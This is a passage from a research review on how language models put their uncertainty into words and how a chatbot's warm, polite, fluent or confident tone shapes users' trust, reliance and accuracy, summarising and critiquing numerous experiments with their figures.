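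The researchers applied this measure to explanations that GPT-4 gave when judging whether political statements were true. The scores had a correlation of only 0.3 with the model's certainty about its verdicts. In a follow-up survey, 467 Americans rated how assertive a sample of explanations sounded. Their ratings had a correlation of nearly 0.6 with the measure's scores, but only 0.145 with the model's certainty. The correlation between the measure's scores and the model's certainty was about 0.05.

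The survey figures exaggerate the problem. To get a wide range of tones, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite each explanation in a more assertive and a less assertive version. They had therefore chosen the tone of two thirds of the texts, which was bound to weaken any link with certainty. The earlier correlation of 0.3 is a fairer estimate. Their measure of "internal certainty" was a score that the model stated when asked, which they rescaled to fit its accuracy. The study therefore compares two forms of expressed confidence, one in prose and one in numbers, and shows that they can disagree within a single reply.

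Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, built a cheaper tool for short answers. They collected 50,000 ratings of hedged sentences from online workers and trained a small model to predict them. Its typical error was about 7 points on a 100-point scale, compared with about 17 for GPT-5 with the scoring prompt from Yona and colleagues. But the researchers had discarded ratings far from the average for each level of confidence, keeping only 12,762. The tool therefore predicts a consensus that real readers may not share. Tao and colleagues note that 30% and 70% are both reasonable readings of "I believe the answer is apple."

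They used the tool to compare models' wording with whether their answers were right. The models answered questions from SimpleQA, first with no special instructions and then with an instruction to hedge when uncertain. AUC is again the chance that a right answer sounds surer than a wrong one:

| Model | Calibration error, default | Calibration error, told to hedge | AUC, default | AUC, told to hedge |
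|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| GPT-5 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.53 |

Tao and colleagues conclude that models are aware of their uncertainty but need explicit instructions to show it. This conclusion fits Claude Sonnet 4 much better than GPT-5, whose wording stayed nearly uninformative. Giving GPT-5 more room to reason before answering improved its hedges.

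Some of the gains in calibration don't require self-knowledge. GPT-5 mini answers only about 20% of SimpleQA correctly, so a model that sounded less sure about everything would be better calibrated on it. A general drop in confidence doesn't raise AUC, but Tao and colleagues counted refusals as answers with zero confidence, so Claude's improvement reflects which questions it declined as well as how it worded its other answers.

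The results also differ from those of Yona and colleagues, who compared hedges with internal confidence rather than with correctness. A model could do well when its hedges are compared only with correctness by hedging on questions that look obscure. Users would benefit, even though the hedges would reflect little of the model's own confidence in particular answers.

Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, found similarly mixed results when they used people's interpretations of 115 phrases to score answers by GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1. The scores separated right from wrong answers better than chance in seven of eight combinations of model and dataset, but worse than chance for GPT-4o on school maths problems.

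Duan and colleagues respond by learning a separate value for each phrase from each model's record of right and wrong answers. Software could use these values to decide which answers need checking. But a person reading the chat would still give "very likely" its ordinary meaning, so the values don't help that reader unless someone translates the model's phrases. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) instead change the model, using human readings of hedges as the target for training.

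### Do models know what the words mean?

The evidence mostly suggests that models interpret probability words as people do, so when a model hedges badly, misunderstanding these words is probably not the cause. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) compares several models' numerical readings of probability words with averages from 20 human studies. All the models ranked the words in the same order as people and mostly gave similar values. The models' values varied most for "possible", a word people also disagree about.

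Choosing a phrase to express doubt is harder than interpreting one. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) gave nine models sets of 100 simulated forecasts for an event such as a flood, with values such as 0.08, 0.06 and 0.12. Each model had to pick one of seven phrases for how likely the event was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for how certain the forecast was, from "completely uncertain" to "completely certain". The score, from 0 to 1, is higher when a model uses stronger words for higher values and lower when it leaves words unused.

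On likelihood, GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 and chose the same word whenever it was given the same forecasts. Its choices were also close to the values experts assign to the phrases, with an average error of 0.08. The next best model, Qwen3 32B, scored 0.78, and most of the others, nearly all of them small, scored much lower. On certainty, no model scored above 0.40, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.37. The models kept choosing middling phrases such as "somewhat certain". Giving them the summary statistics directly did not help, so Cerda-Mardini and colleagues conclude that the difficulty lies in putting numbers into words.

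The certainty scores may be too harsh. The researchers varied certainty by changing how many past observations each simulated forecast represented, from 50 to 950. Even with 50 observations, the standard formula gives the forecasts a standard deviation of at most about 7 percentage points. "Highly uncertain" would be an odd description of any of these forecasts, yet models lost points for never using it. When the researchers rescored the answers by the actual spread of the forecasts, GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.57, still far below its result for likelihood.

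At least one recent model can therefore choose a suitable word for a probability it is given. In an ordinary answer, the model has to draw on its own internal confidence instead. Hedging may go wrong at that step in the strongest models, but no group has tested the same model on both tasks.

### Hedges and hesitations that carry no information

A hedge can sound natural and still tell the reader nothing about the answer. Suppose a model is right on a share *a* of questions, and hedges a share *h*ᵣ of its right answers and *h*ᵥ of its wrong ones. The chance that a hedged answer is right is

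$$P(\text{right}\mid\text{hedged})=\frac{a\,h_r}{a\,h_r+(1-a)\,h_v}$$

If the model is right 80% of the time and hedges 30% of its answers regardless of whether they are right, 80% of its hedged answers are right, the same as its unhedged answers. If it hedges 15% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones, only 50% of its hedged answers are right, compared with about 89% of its unhedged ones. The model might sound equally human in both cases, but its hedges help users decide which answers to check only in the second, where it hedges slightly less often (24% of answers).

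Politeness pushes a model to hedge more than its doubt warrants. In the experiment by Ulmer and colleagues, models hedged more when answering a monarch, though the questions were no harder. A reader who took those hedges at face value would doubt too many good answers, while one who learned to dismiss them as manners would also dismiss the hedges that did reflect doubt.

The same problem could arise in speech. A person who says "um" before a date may be struggling to remember it, and Tao and colleagues point out that intonation, pitch and hesitation often signal doubt in ways that text-based measures don't capture. A developer who wants a synthetic voice to sound lifelike could insert an "um" every few sentences. If the software that adds them has no access to the model's internal confidence, they will occur before right and wrong answers alike, and listeners may hear doubt that is unrelated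 to the model's confidence.

A developer could instead add a pause only where the model gives conflicting answers when sampled repeatedly. In any single exchange, the two voices might sound equally natural.

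## Does a friendlier or more fluent tone make people believe wrong answers?

A chatbot's tone can change what people believe even when it is unrelated to whether an answer is right. A friendly tone might make users more willing to accept everything the chatbot writes, or it might make them worse at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. The first effect does little harm if the chatbot is nearly always right, and can help people who would otherwise reject good answers, but the second does harm whenever the chatbot makes mistakes. Researchers can separate the two effects only by showing people both right and wrong answers, and not every experiment has done so.

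### Ratings of false answers

*Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an online experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar. The researchers told 477 people that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each participant chose a prompt from a list and received false information in either a more or a less conversational style. One reply claimed that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer. Participants then rated the chatbot's credibility. Those who got the more conversational replies were more likely to find the information credible, even when it was blatantly wrong.

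Liao and Sundar explain this by the "negative machine heuristic", a mental shortcut in which people assume that a machine lacks human intuition and can't make subjective judgements. This makes them wary of its advice before they have examined it. A conversational reply seems less mechanical, so people apply the shortcut less and become less wary. Sundar adds that such a reply seems tailored to the user's question. A human-sounding reply might also have weakened the opposite assumption, which many people hold, that AI is more objective and accurate than humans. If so, the loss of wariness had the larger effect here.

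Every reply was false, so the experiment can't show whether a conversational style would have raised belief in true health information as much. Participants also saw only one exchange and didn't have to act on it. McVerry gives no figure for the size of the effect.

Radboud University's research page *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots* describes work by its communication scientists in which users rated an eloquent system that gave incorrect information as highly as a curt one that gave correct answers. The systems differed in both style and accuracy, so this comparison alone doesn't show whether fluency made up for the errors or participants missed the errors and cared little about style. Ratings of an eloquent, correct system and a curt, incorrect one would show which explanation is right. The page gives no sample size or scores.

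### Acting on wrong answers

People may rate an answer as credible and still check it before they use it. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) tested what people do when they can check. They gave 199 people six difficult multiple-choice questions, each with an answer from a GPT-4.1 chatbot. The chatbot's answers were wrong for three questions, chosen at random, and right for the other three. Participants could question the chatbot further, search the web or use any other tool, and could earn a £0.10 bonus per question for accuracy.

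The researchers randomly assigned each participant to a neutral or a warm chatbot. The warm chatbot's prepared answers had the same content as the neutral ones, but they opened with "Amazing question!", used emojis and emotional words, and ended with an offer to explore the topic further.

The table shows the effect of warmth as an odds ratio. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a ratio of 2 means warmth doubled the odds. The *p*-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if warmth had no effect.

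| Outcome | Odds ratio, warm against neutral | *p* |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the chatbot when it was wrong | 2.1 | 0.030 |
| Agreed with the chatbot when it was right | 1.9 | 0.057 |
| Answered correctly when the chatbot was wrong | 0.7 | 0.347 |
| Answered correctly, all questions | 1.2 | 0.225 |

A participant who would agree with 35% of the neutral chatbot's wrong answers would agree with about 53% of the warm one's. The estimate is imprecise, and the data are compatible with odds ratios from about 1.1 to 3.9.

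Yazan and colleagues emphasise the effect on wrong answers because only that effect was statistically significant. But the effect on right answers was nearly as large, so the results look more like a general tendency to agree with the warm chatbot than a reduced ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The extra agreement with wrong answers did not clearly reduce accuracy. Each question had four options, so some participants who accepted the warm chatbot's wrong answer might otherwise have picked a different wrong one. Accuracy may also have dropped by too little for the experiment to detect.

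The experiment may understate the effect of warmth. Participants rated the neutral chatbot's warmth at 4.8 out of 7 on average and the warm one's at 5.7, so the experiment compared a fairly warm chatbot with a warmer one. The regression also adjusts for participants' trust in chatbots, which they reported after the task. If the warm chatbot raised that trust, the adjustment would have removed part of its effect.

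In everyday use, a warm model may also be wrong more often, as Ibrahim and colleagues found, and this effect would multiply with users' greater tendency to believe its errors. If a model's error rate rose from 20% to 27%, and users' agreement with its errors rose from 35% to 53%, users would accept wrong answers on about 14% of all questions, double the original 7%.

### Greetings and persuasive explanations

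A greeting on its own changes behaviour much less. In *REL-A.I*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) adapted the trivia game from their work on hedges and boosters. Players see only the opening words of an answer and choose whether to rely on it or look it up. Fifty people played 30 rounds with each of two AI agents. Both agents used the same mix of confident, moderate and doubtful phrases, but one began half its replies with a greeting such as "I'm happy to help!"

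On average, the greetings raised ratings of the agent's warmth by 33% and of its competence by 8%, but they raised reliance by only 1.7%. "I'm happy to help!" raised reliance the most, by 2.9%, while "I'm here to help" had almost no effect. One garbled greeting, "I can assist with you that," lowered ratings of human-likeness by 8% but still raised reliance by 1.7%, which suggests that a greeting can increase reliance without making the agent sound more human.

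Zhou and colleagues grouped participants by how much better or worse they rated the greeting agent than the plain one. Across the groups, the change in reliance correlated at 0.96 with the change in perceived competence and at 0.78 with the change in perceived warmth. Reliance varied by up to 30% with perceived competence, which was the dominant factor when the researchers analysed warmth, competence and human-likeness together. The direction of cause is uncertain because participants rated the agents after the game, and those who had often relied on an agent may have judged it more competent as a result.

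Other parts of the context had larger effects than greetings. People relied about 10% more on answers to questions that involved calculation, even when the agent expressed the same confidence. They also relied less on a moderately confident phrase from an agent that usually sounded certain than on the same phrase from one that usually sounded doubtful.

Explanations can increase reliance without changing accuracy. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), 320 people judged either whether students had passed a course or whether adults earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw a prediction by GPT-4o, and some also read an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. After each case, all participants learned whether they had chosen correctly.

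Accuracy did not change significantly as the explanations became more persuasive, although the researchers had expected it to fall. The type of explanation accounted for about 1% of the variation in accuracy and 3% of the variation in how often people followed GPT-4o. The explanations made people follow both right and wrong predictions more often.

A formula shows how this can happen. Let *q* be the share of predictions that are right, and let *a*ᵣ and *a*ᵥ be the shares of right and wrong predictions that people follow. With two possible answers, anyone who rejects a wrong prediction must choose the right answer, so

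$$\text{accuracy}=q\,a_r+(1-q)(1-a_v)$$

GPT-4o was right about 70% of the time. If people follow 80% of its right predictions and 60% of its wrong ones, their accuracy is 68%. If an explanation raises both percentages by 5 points, their accuracy rises to 70%, even though they accept more wrong predictions. If the model were right only half the time, their accuracy would stay the same. Steady accuracy is therefore only weak evidence that an explanation hasn't made wrong answers more convincing.

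Marusich and colleagues also found signs that the more persuasive explanations made people slower and worse at telling right predictions from wrong ones. They had not planned these analyses, so the results need confirmation. The experiment also does not isolate the effect of fluent wording, because all the explanations gave reasons and the extremely persuasive ones used exaggerated and manipulative language.

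### A polite chatbot whose errors fooled fewer people

In *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*, Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin report the opposite effect. They gave a hard 30-question quiz to 196 students at a university and a military academy. Seventy-six worked alone, 68 had help from a neutral chatbot and 52 from a polite one. The chatbots gave right answers to 21 questions and plausible false ones to the other nine. Students learned immediately after each question whether their answer was correct. Those working alone got 39% right, compared with 68% for those with the neutral chatbot and 69% for those with the polite one.

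Pak and colleagues report that students followed the chatbot to a wrong answer 25% of the time with the neutral version and 20% with the polite one. They followed it to a right answer 64% and 62% of the time. The researchers treat the first pair of figures as shares of the wrong answers and the second pair as shares of the right answers, and they call the benefit of politeness modest.

The quiz scores don't fit that interpretation. If students had followed 62% of the polite chatbot's 21 right answers and 20% of its nine wrong ones, they could have scored at most about 67%, but they averaged 69%. The scores do fit if the rates are shares of all 30 questions. In that case, students followed about 91% of the neutral chatbot's right answers and 83% of its wrong ones, compared with 89% and 67% for the polite chatbot. The gap would be 8 points with the neutral chatbot and 22 with the polite one,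 which would mean students were substantially better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the chatbot was polite.

The researchers suggest that politeness made students pay more attention. Students with the polite chatbot rated the quiz as more mentally demanding (4.7 against 3.8), although they did not trust the chatbot significantly more or less. Students may instead have examined the polite tone more closely because it was unfamiliar, but the researchers consider this less likely because each reply contained only two politeness markers, such as "with respect".

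The way they made the replies polite suggests another explanation. They prompted an AI model to add politeness markers, but also to make the text less conversational and more like an encyclopedia entry. One polite reply falsely credits an Italian immigrant with designing Hearst Castle, a mansion in California, and ends with "New light on his forgotten instrumental credit warrants polite further inquiry." That sentence is stiff and hard to read, and it almost invites the reader to check the claim. If the other polite replies were similar, the experiment compared ordinary chatbot prose with formal, awkward prose, and the awkwardness may have made students more wary.

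### Who checks an answer?

Liao and Sundar also tested whether a verification tool could offset the effect of a conversational style. Some participants saw an icon warning that information might be incorrect. Others had an optional button for checking whether evidence supported the reply, or a button they had to click before continuing. A control group had no tool. According to McVerry, trust fell only among people who clicked a button, and nearly half of those with the optional button clicked it.

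The icon probably failed because it gave participants no reason to doubt one reply more than another, while the button led to information about the particular claim. When clicking was optional, self-selection may have added to the difference, since people who already doubted the reply had more reason to click. But that can't explain a fall in trust among people who had to click.

In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, participants could check the chatbot's answers however they liked, and whether they checked depended more on habit than on the answer. A browser extension recorded the pages they visited. Of the 199 participants, 82 visited ordinary websites on all six questions and 63 did so on none. People with more trust in chatbots checked less. Participants were not detectably more likely to check wrong answers than right ones. Warmth made no detectable difference to checking either,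 which suggests that it increased agreement in some other way, though the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect.

Visiting ordinary websites did not make participants more accurate. The researchers had chosen questions on which online sources conflict or are easy to misread. One question was which single man-eating animal had caused the most deaths. The correct answer was the Champawat tigress, but the chatbot gave the *Anopheles* mosquito, which is a genus of insects. Searching online for a question like this can turn up plenty of support for the wrong answer.

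People who consulted other AI tools got more questions right overall, but the benefit was significant only when the original chatbot was right. A second AI system may therefore have helped mainly by reassuring doubtful users about correct answers.

### Why do the experiments disagree?

Differences in tone probably explain much of the conflict. "Warm", "polite" and "conversational" replies may have little in common. Yazan and colleagues added enthusiasm and emojis to short answers, while Pak and colleagues added formal courtesy to encyclopedia-style paragraphs. The polite replies seem to have been less fluent than the neutral ones, so the students' greater caution is consistent with fluent text making people less cautious. A direct test would compare easy-to-read polite replies with hard-to-read ones.

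The measured effect of tone also depends on whether a study looks at ratings or behaviour. Greetings had about 20 times as large an effect on perceived warmth as on reliance, and politeness changed students' answers without significantly changing their trust ratings. Tone can even move trust and behaviour in opposite directions. In *The Bots of Persuasion* (Genç, Niforatos and colleagues, 2026), 360 people each talked about donating to charity with one of eight chatbots, one for each combination of optimistic or pessimistic, authoritative or submissive, and emotional or rational wording.

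The combined personality did not affect donations. However, people who talked to pessimistic chatbots tended to give more, even though they found them less trustworthy and less competent. Donations generally rose with trust in the chatbot, but Genç and colleagues suggest that pessimistic wording can make people more compliant by causing negative emotions, which could outweigh the loss of trust. A donation has no correct answer, so this experiment is about persuasion more than belief in errors. Still, it shows that a researcher who measured only trust could misjudge how tone affects behavior.

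Yazan and colleagues cite earlier research with similarly mixed results. In one experiment, users trusted an extroverted AI financial adviser more even though its guidance was worse. In another, warmth made a chatbot seem less risky but did not make people more willing to accept it.

Learning from feedback is a less convincing explanation. Pak and colleagues told students after every question whether they were right, so they could learn that the chatbot often made errors, while Liao and Sundar's participants had only one exchange. But Marusich and colleagues also gave participants feedback after every case, and explanations still made them follow more wrong predictions.

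The stakes might matter too, but none of these experiments varied them. Players in the trivia game knew their points would not affect their pay, and participants who read about ginger and cancer were not choosing a treatment. A patient with a real decision to make might read more carefully, or might be more receptive to a comforting reply. But a serious subject is not enough to make people careful. Yazan and colleagues cite an experiment on medical questions in which people with access to AI checked facts less and performed worse than people without it.

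Feeling knowledgeable about a topic may not protect people from a chatbot's errors. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, participants who felt more familiar with a topic were more likely to agree with the chatbot's wrong answers. A rise of one standard deviation in familiarity multiplied the odds of agreeing by about 1.5. Participants who rated their knowledge of chatbots and AI more highly were more likely to answer correctly when the chatbot was wrong, and a rise of one standard deviation in that rating also multiplied the odds by about 1.5.

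## Do expressions of doubt help people rely on a model more wisely?

If a friendly tone can lead people to accept wrong answers, a doubtful one might make them more careful. Experiments on this question measure three outcomes that are easy to confuse. Trust is an attitude, such as how reliable people think a chatbot is or whether they would use it again. Agreement is how often a person's final answer matches the model's. Accuracy is how often that final answer is right. People who trust a chatbot less may still copy its answer because they have no better one, and rejecting more of its answers doesn't help them if those answers were right.

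### Matching the wording to internal confidence

The default explanations that Steyvers and colleagues tested gave readers little idea which answers were right, although the models' probabilities contained that information. To try to put it into words, the researchers prompted three models to explain each answer in nine ways, combining three levels of confidence ("I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" and "I am sure") with three lengths (long, short, and no reasons). The 179 participants each saw 40 answers and estimated the probability that each was right.

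Participants' estimates rose with the confidence of the wording for all three models, and they also rose with length. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words, against 34 for its short ones. The extra words did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones: the average AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for statements without reasons. Both figures are close to chance partly because the researchers had rotated the wordings, so "I am sure" was no more common on answers with high internal confidence than on others.

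Telling a model to sound unsure can also change the content of its reply. GPT-3.5 correctly answered that two carts that collide and stick together have the same velocity, but one short explanation it wrote when told to sound unsure ended by naming a different option as correct.

To link wording to internal confidence, the researchers used a rule with two thresholds, θ₁ and θ₂. If the model's internal confidence in an answer is *p*, the rule chooses the wording *s*:

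$$s=\begin{cases}\text{"I am not sure"} & \text{if } p\le\theta_1\\ \text{"I am somewhat sure"} & \text{if } \theta_1<p\le\theta_2\\ \text{"I am sure"} & \text{if } p>\theta_2\end{cases}$$

For GPT-3.5, the thresholds were 0.65 and 0.75. An answer with an internal confidence of 0.46 would get "I am not sure", one at 0.70 "I am somewhat sure", and one at 0.90 "I am sure". The researchers simulated the rule instead of running a new experiment, keeping a participant's estimate only if the participant had happened to see the wording the rule would have chosen.

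| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM2 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error, model | 0.104 | 0.154 | 0.141 |
| Calibration error, people, default wording | 0.264 | 0.291 | 0.165 |
| Calibration error, people, matched wording | 0.150 | 0.225 | 0.111 |
| AUC, model | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| AUC, people, default wording | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| AUC, people, matched wording | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

Matched wording closed between a third and two thirds of the gap in AUC between people and models. With GPT-4o mini, people became better calibrated than the model, whose own probabilities were somewhat too low. These results are slightly optimistic because the researchers chose the thresholds that worked best on the same data. Averaged over all the thresholds they tried for GPT-3.5, people's calibration error was 0.203 and their AUC was 0.649, still better than with default explanations.

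The AUC rose as well, so people had not simply become less confident overall. Participants could judge the answers better without knowing anything about the subject. They only had to trust "I am sure" more than "I am not sure", because the wording reflected the model's internal confidence.

The better estimates did not improve participants' decisions. On the multiple-choice questions, participants also picked an answer, and they agreed with the model 82% of the time. Their accuracy was about the same as the model's (51% against 52% with GPT-3.5) and did not rise under the matching rule. When they overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time.

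Doubt about one answer does not reveal which of the others is right. Suppose a user who knows nothing about the subject abandons the model's answer and picks at random from the other three options. Switching pays only if

$$\frac{1-p}{3}>p,\qquad\text{that is, when}\quad p<\frac{1}{4}$$

On a yes-or-no question, users are more likely to be right if they switch to the other answer whenever *p*, the probability that the model's answer is correct, is below one half. Expressions of doubt should therefore improve decisions more when there are few alternatives, or when users can look up the answer.

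### "I'm not sure" and "It's not clear"

Both conditions held in an experiment by Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), reported in *I'm Not Sure, But*. They gave 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any resources. One group worked without AI. The other three saw replies from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on four of the eight questions. The researchers adapted these replies, including links, from real ones by Microsoft's Copilot in Bing. One of the three groups saw plain replies. For the other two, the researchers added doubt to a random half of the replies, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") or impersonally ("It's not clear, but it seems...").

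| | Plain replies | First-person doubt | Impersonal doubt | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer as the AI | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Correct answer | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Confidence in the AI's answers (1–5) | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 | – |
| Willingness to use the AI (1–5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | – |

First-person doubt differed significantly from plain replies on all four measures, and impersonal doubt on none. Accuracy rose with first-person doubt even though the hedges were random and so contained no information about which answers were wrong. Checking probably explains the gain, since a search can expose a wrong answer or confirm a right one, and participants in the first-person group reported searching the internet for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the unhedged ones. In an exploratory analysis, Kim and colleagues attributed the gain to less agreement with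 wrong answers, although participants still accepted some of them.

The hedges may also have made people more careful in general. Within the first-person group, accuracy was almost the same on hedged answers (75.7%) as on unhedged ones (73.6%), and well above the 63.9% in the group that saw only plain replies. But people with no AI did just as well, and they worked faster than people who saw plain replies (1.6 minutes per question against 2.1). The hedges seem to have offset the harm from an engine that was wrong half the time, without making it more useful than having no AI.

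Comparing first-person and impersonal doubt matters for natural-sounding assistants because "I" is typical of human-like text. The evidence that first-person doubt works better is weaker than it appears in the table. The two groups did not differ significantly in agreement or accuracy. When Kim and colleagues compared hedged and unhedged replies within each group, impersonal doubt lowered agreement more, from 84.7% to 70.9%. First-person doubt lowered it from 79.5% to 73.4%, which was not a significant change.

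One clear difference between the phrasings was that only first-person doubt made people less willing to use the engine. One participant called the engine "very non-committal". Neither phrasing changed how human-like the engine seemed, so if "I'm not sure" works better, it is probably not because it makes readers think of a person. Microsoft now gives first-person doubt as an example in its design guidance for AI products, but warns that measures against overreliance can backfire and need testing with real users.

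People followed hedged replies far more often in the medical experiment than in Zhou and colleagues' trivia game, where players relied on answers beginning "I'm not sure, maybe it's" only 4% of the time. Those players saw only the opening words. In the medical experiment, a full paragraph with links followed each hedge and may have restored much of the confidence that the hedge removed. Steyvers and colleagues similarly found that longer explanations raised people's confidence. Part of the difference is also coincidence, since people without AI gave the same answer as the engine 58% of the time.

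### Scores at different levels of detail

Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, repeated much of this design with a newer model, GPT-4o mini. They took questions from the same medical collection and again made half the model's answers wrong, but showed its uncertainty as scores rather than in words. They divided 192 participants into four groups. The first saw a single score for the whole answer. The second saw a diagram that divided the answer into claims, each with its own score. The third saw the answer with each word shaded according to its uncertainty, and the fourth saw no measure of uncertainty.

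None of the displays improved accuracy, which was between 62% and 66% in all four groups. Shading individual words raised agreement from 67% to 73%, with an increase of about 6 points for both right and wrong answers. The shading was based on the probability the model gave each word while writing. Most words in fluent text are easy to predict, so the shading may have made the answers look mostly certain.

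The diagram of claims did not change agreement, but people who saw it opened links and searched the web less often than people who were shown no uncertainty. They also became less sure of their own answers. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram let people assess reliability without outside sources. Since participants' accuracy did not improve, the diagram may instead have given them a false sense of having checked. The displays also differed in visual design and in how uncertainty was estimated, so the experiment can't fully isolate the effect of detail.

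People who saw a single score followed fewer right answers (77% versus 83%) and more wrong ones (55% versus 52%) than people who saw no score, though this pattern was not statistically significant. The researchers deliberately used scores of the quality that current methods produce, which are often too high even for wrong answers. A display based on such scores can't reliably warn people about wrong answers.

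### Confident wording hides flaws in reasoning

People may also use a model's tone to decide how closely to read its reasoning. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 participants an image with a short moral scenario, a model's step-by-step reasoning, and its verdict on whether the conduct was acceptable. Some of the reasoning was sound. In the rest, the researchers had left out a step or added a contradiction or an invented detail. They worded the reasoning in a hedged ("perhaps", "seems"), neutral or confident ("definitely", "it is evident that") tone, and asked participants whether it contained an error.

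| Tone | Reported an error | Agreement with verdict (1–7) | Trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 50.4% | 3.70 | 2.56 |
| Neutral | 47.0% | 3.85 | 2.70 |
| Confident | 40.5% | 3.78 | 2.70 |

Confident wording significantly reduced error reports compared with neutral wording, but did not significantly change agreement or trust. Hedging raised error reports by only about 3 points over neutral wording, which is within the margin of error. These results are therefore stronger evidence that confident wording does harm than that hedging helps.

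The percentages in the table seem to include responses to the sound reasoning, in which 15.5% of participants reported an error that did not exist. The table's percentages average 46%, which is closer to the average for all four kinds of reasoning (about 48%) than to the share of planted flaws that participants caught (about 58%). Some of the drop under confident wording may therefore come from fewer false alarms. But Park and colleagues found the strongest effect for missing steps, which were also the hardest flaw to notice. Participants caught 39% of them, compared with 69% of contradictions.

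Participants who missed a flaw in the reasoning trusted the model almost as much as those who read sound reasoning (3.12 against 3.23), while those who spotted one trusted it much less (1.99). Moral verdicts are hard to check against outside evidence, so tone might matter less when people can look up the answer.

### First impressions and known errors

In the largest of these experiments, confidence labels had only a small effect. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed 5,151 American adults a screenshot of a chatbot answering one question, about snake plant care, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. The answer was either right or wrong, and one of the wrong answers advised watering the plant every day. Some screenshots also had a high or low confidence label, a percentage (85% or 30%), links to sources, or sources with a sentence expressing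 confidence or doubt.

On a five-point scale, participants rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 and low-confidence ones at 3.62. Ratings of right and wrong answers differed by about the same amount. Labels and sources alone led to slightly more trust than percentages did. The differences between types of indicator disappeared once participants learned whether the answer was right. Trust then depended almost entirely on correctness, falling by 1.4 points on average after wrong answers and rising by 0.5 after right ones.

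Labels could still be useful despite this result. Once people know whether an answer is right, its label can add nothing about that answer, but in everyday use they often don't find out and must act on their first impression. Participants didn't have to make a decision, so the experiment shows how labels affect trust but not whether they improve choices.

Trust fell further after high-confidence indicators (by 0.57 points on average) than after low-confidence ones (0.41). Warren and colleagues conclude that people judge confident errors especially harshly, and suggest that labels should err on the side of caution. The difference is small, and some of it may arise because high-confidence answers started with higher ratings and had further to fall.

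People also interpreted the labels differently. Among eight chatbot users the researchers interviewed, some took a confidence percentage as the probability that the answer was right, while others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate or came from the cited source. One interviewee thought high confidence meant the chatbot had already checked its answer, so she wouldn't need to. Even a well-calibrated "85%" could discourage someone who reads it that way from checking the answer.

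### When doubt backfires

Doubt can make people reject answers that are right, which is called underreliance. Warren and colleagues cite an experiment in which highlighting the uncertain parts of a model's output reduced overreliance but also made people more likely to reject correct responses. Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how often the hedged answers are right. Let *q* be that share, and let *d*ᵣ and *d*ᵥ be the amounts by which hedging lowers agreement with right and wrong answers. On yes-or-no questions, hedging changes people's accuracy on those answers by

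$$(1-q)\,d_v-q\,d_r$$

Suppose hedging lowers users' agreement with wrong answers by 15 percentage points and with right ones by 5. Users' accuracy then rises by 5 points if half the hedged answers are right, as in the medical experiment by Kim and colleagues, but falls by 3 points if 90% are right. The benefits found with an engine that is wrong half the time may therefore not apply to a much more accurate assistant that hedges at random.

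An assistant that is accurate overall can still help by hedging selectively, because *q* is its accuracy on only the hedged answers. The formula leaves out any effect of a hedge on how people treat other answers, but occasional doubt may make them more careful with everything.

Users who check hedged answers instead of rejecting them can keep the correct ones, but checking takes time. In the medical experiment, people spent 2.2 minutes on questions with an impersonal hedge and 1.8 minutes on those without one. If an assistant hedged most of its replies, users would constantly need to make this extra effort and might stop. Kim and colleagues hedged half the replies throughout, so their results don't show how many hedges people will tolerate before ignoring them.

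A general disclaimer attaches the same doubt to every answer. In a German online experiment, 508 people read correct information from a chatbot about nanoparticles in sunscreen. Some were also shown a notice that the chatbot's data sources were unknown and might be of poor quality. The notice did not significantly affect how trustworthy people found the chatbot or how credible they found the information. More than half the participants failed a check on whether they had taken in the notice, but excluding them did not substantially change the result.

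In *Judging interactions of a Chatbot*, Kellij and Kerstholt studied statements about reliability together with human-like language. Their 606 Dutch participants watched a two-minute video in which a first responder asked a chatbot about a building on fire. The chatbot used either human-like or machine-like language. Some participants heard nothing about its reliability, some learned beforehand that it was about 75% correct, and others learned this and also saw colours marking the more and less certain parts of its replies.

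Neither the language nor the reliability information significantly affected trust, alone or in combination. Average trust was between 4.7 and 5.0 out of 7 in all six groups, possibly because the differences between the versions were too subtle. Participants rated the human-like chatbot only slightly more human-like than the other (3.1 against 2.9 out of 5), and only 51% of those who had received just the general 75% figure remembered getting any information about reliability. Participants were also watching someone else's conversation and had no decision of their own at stake.

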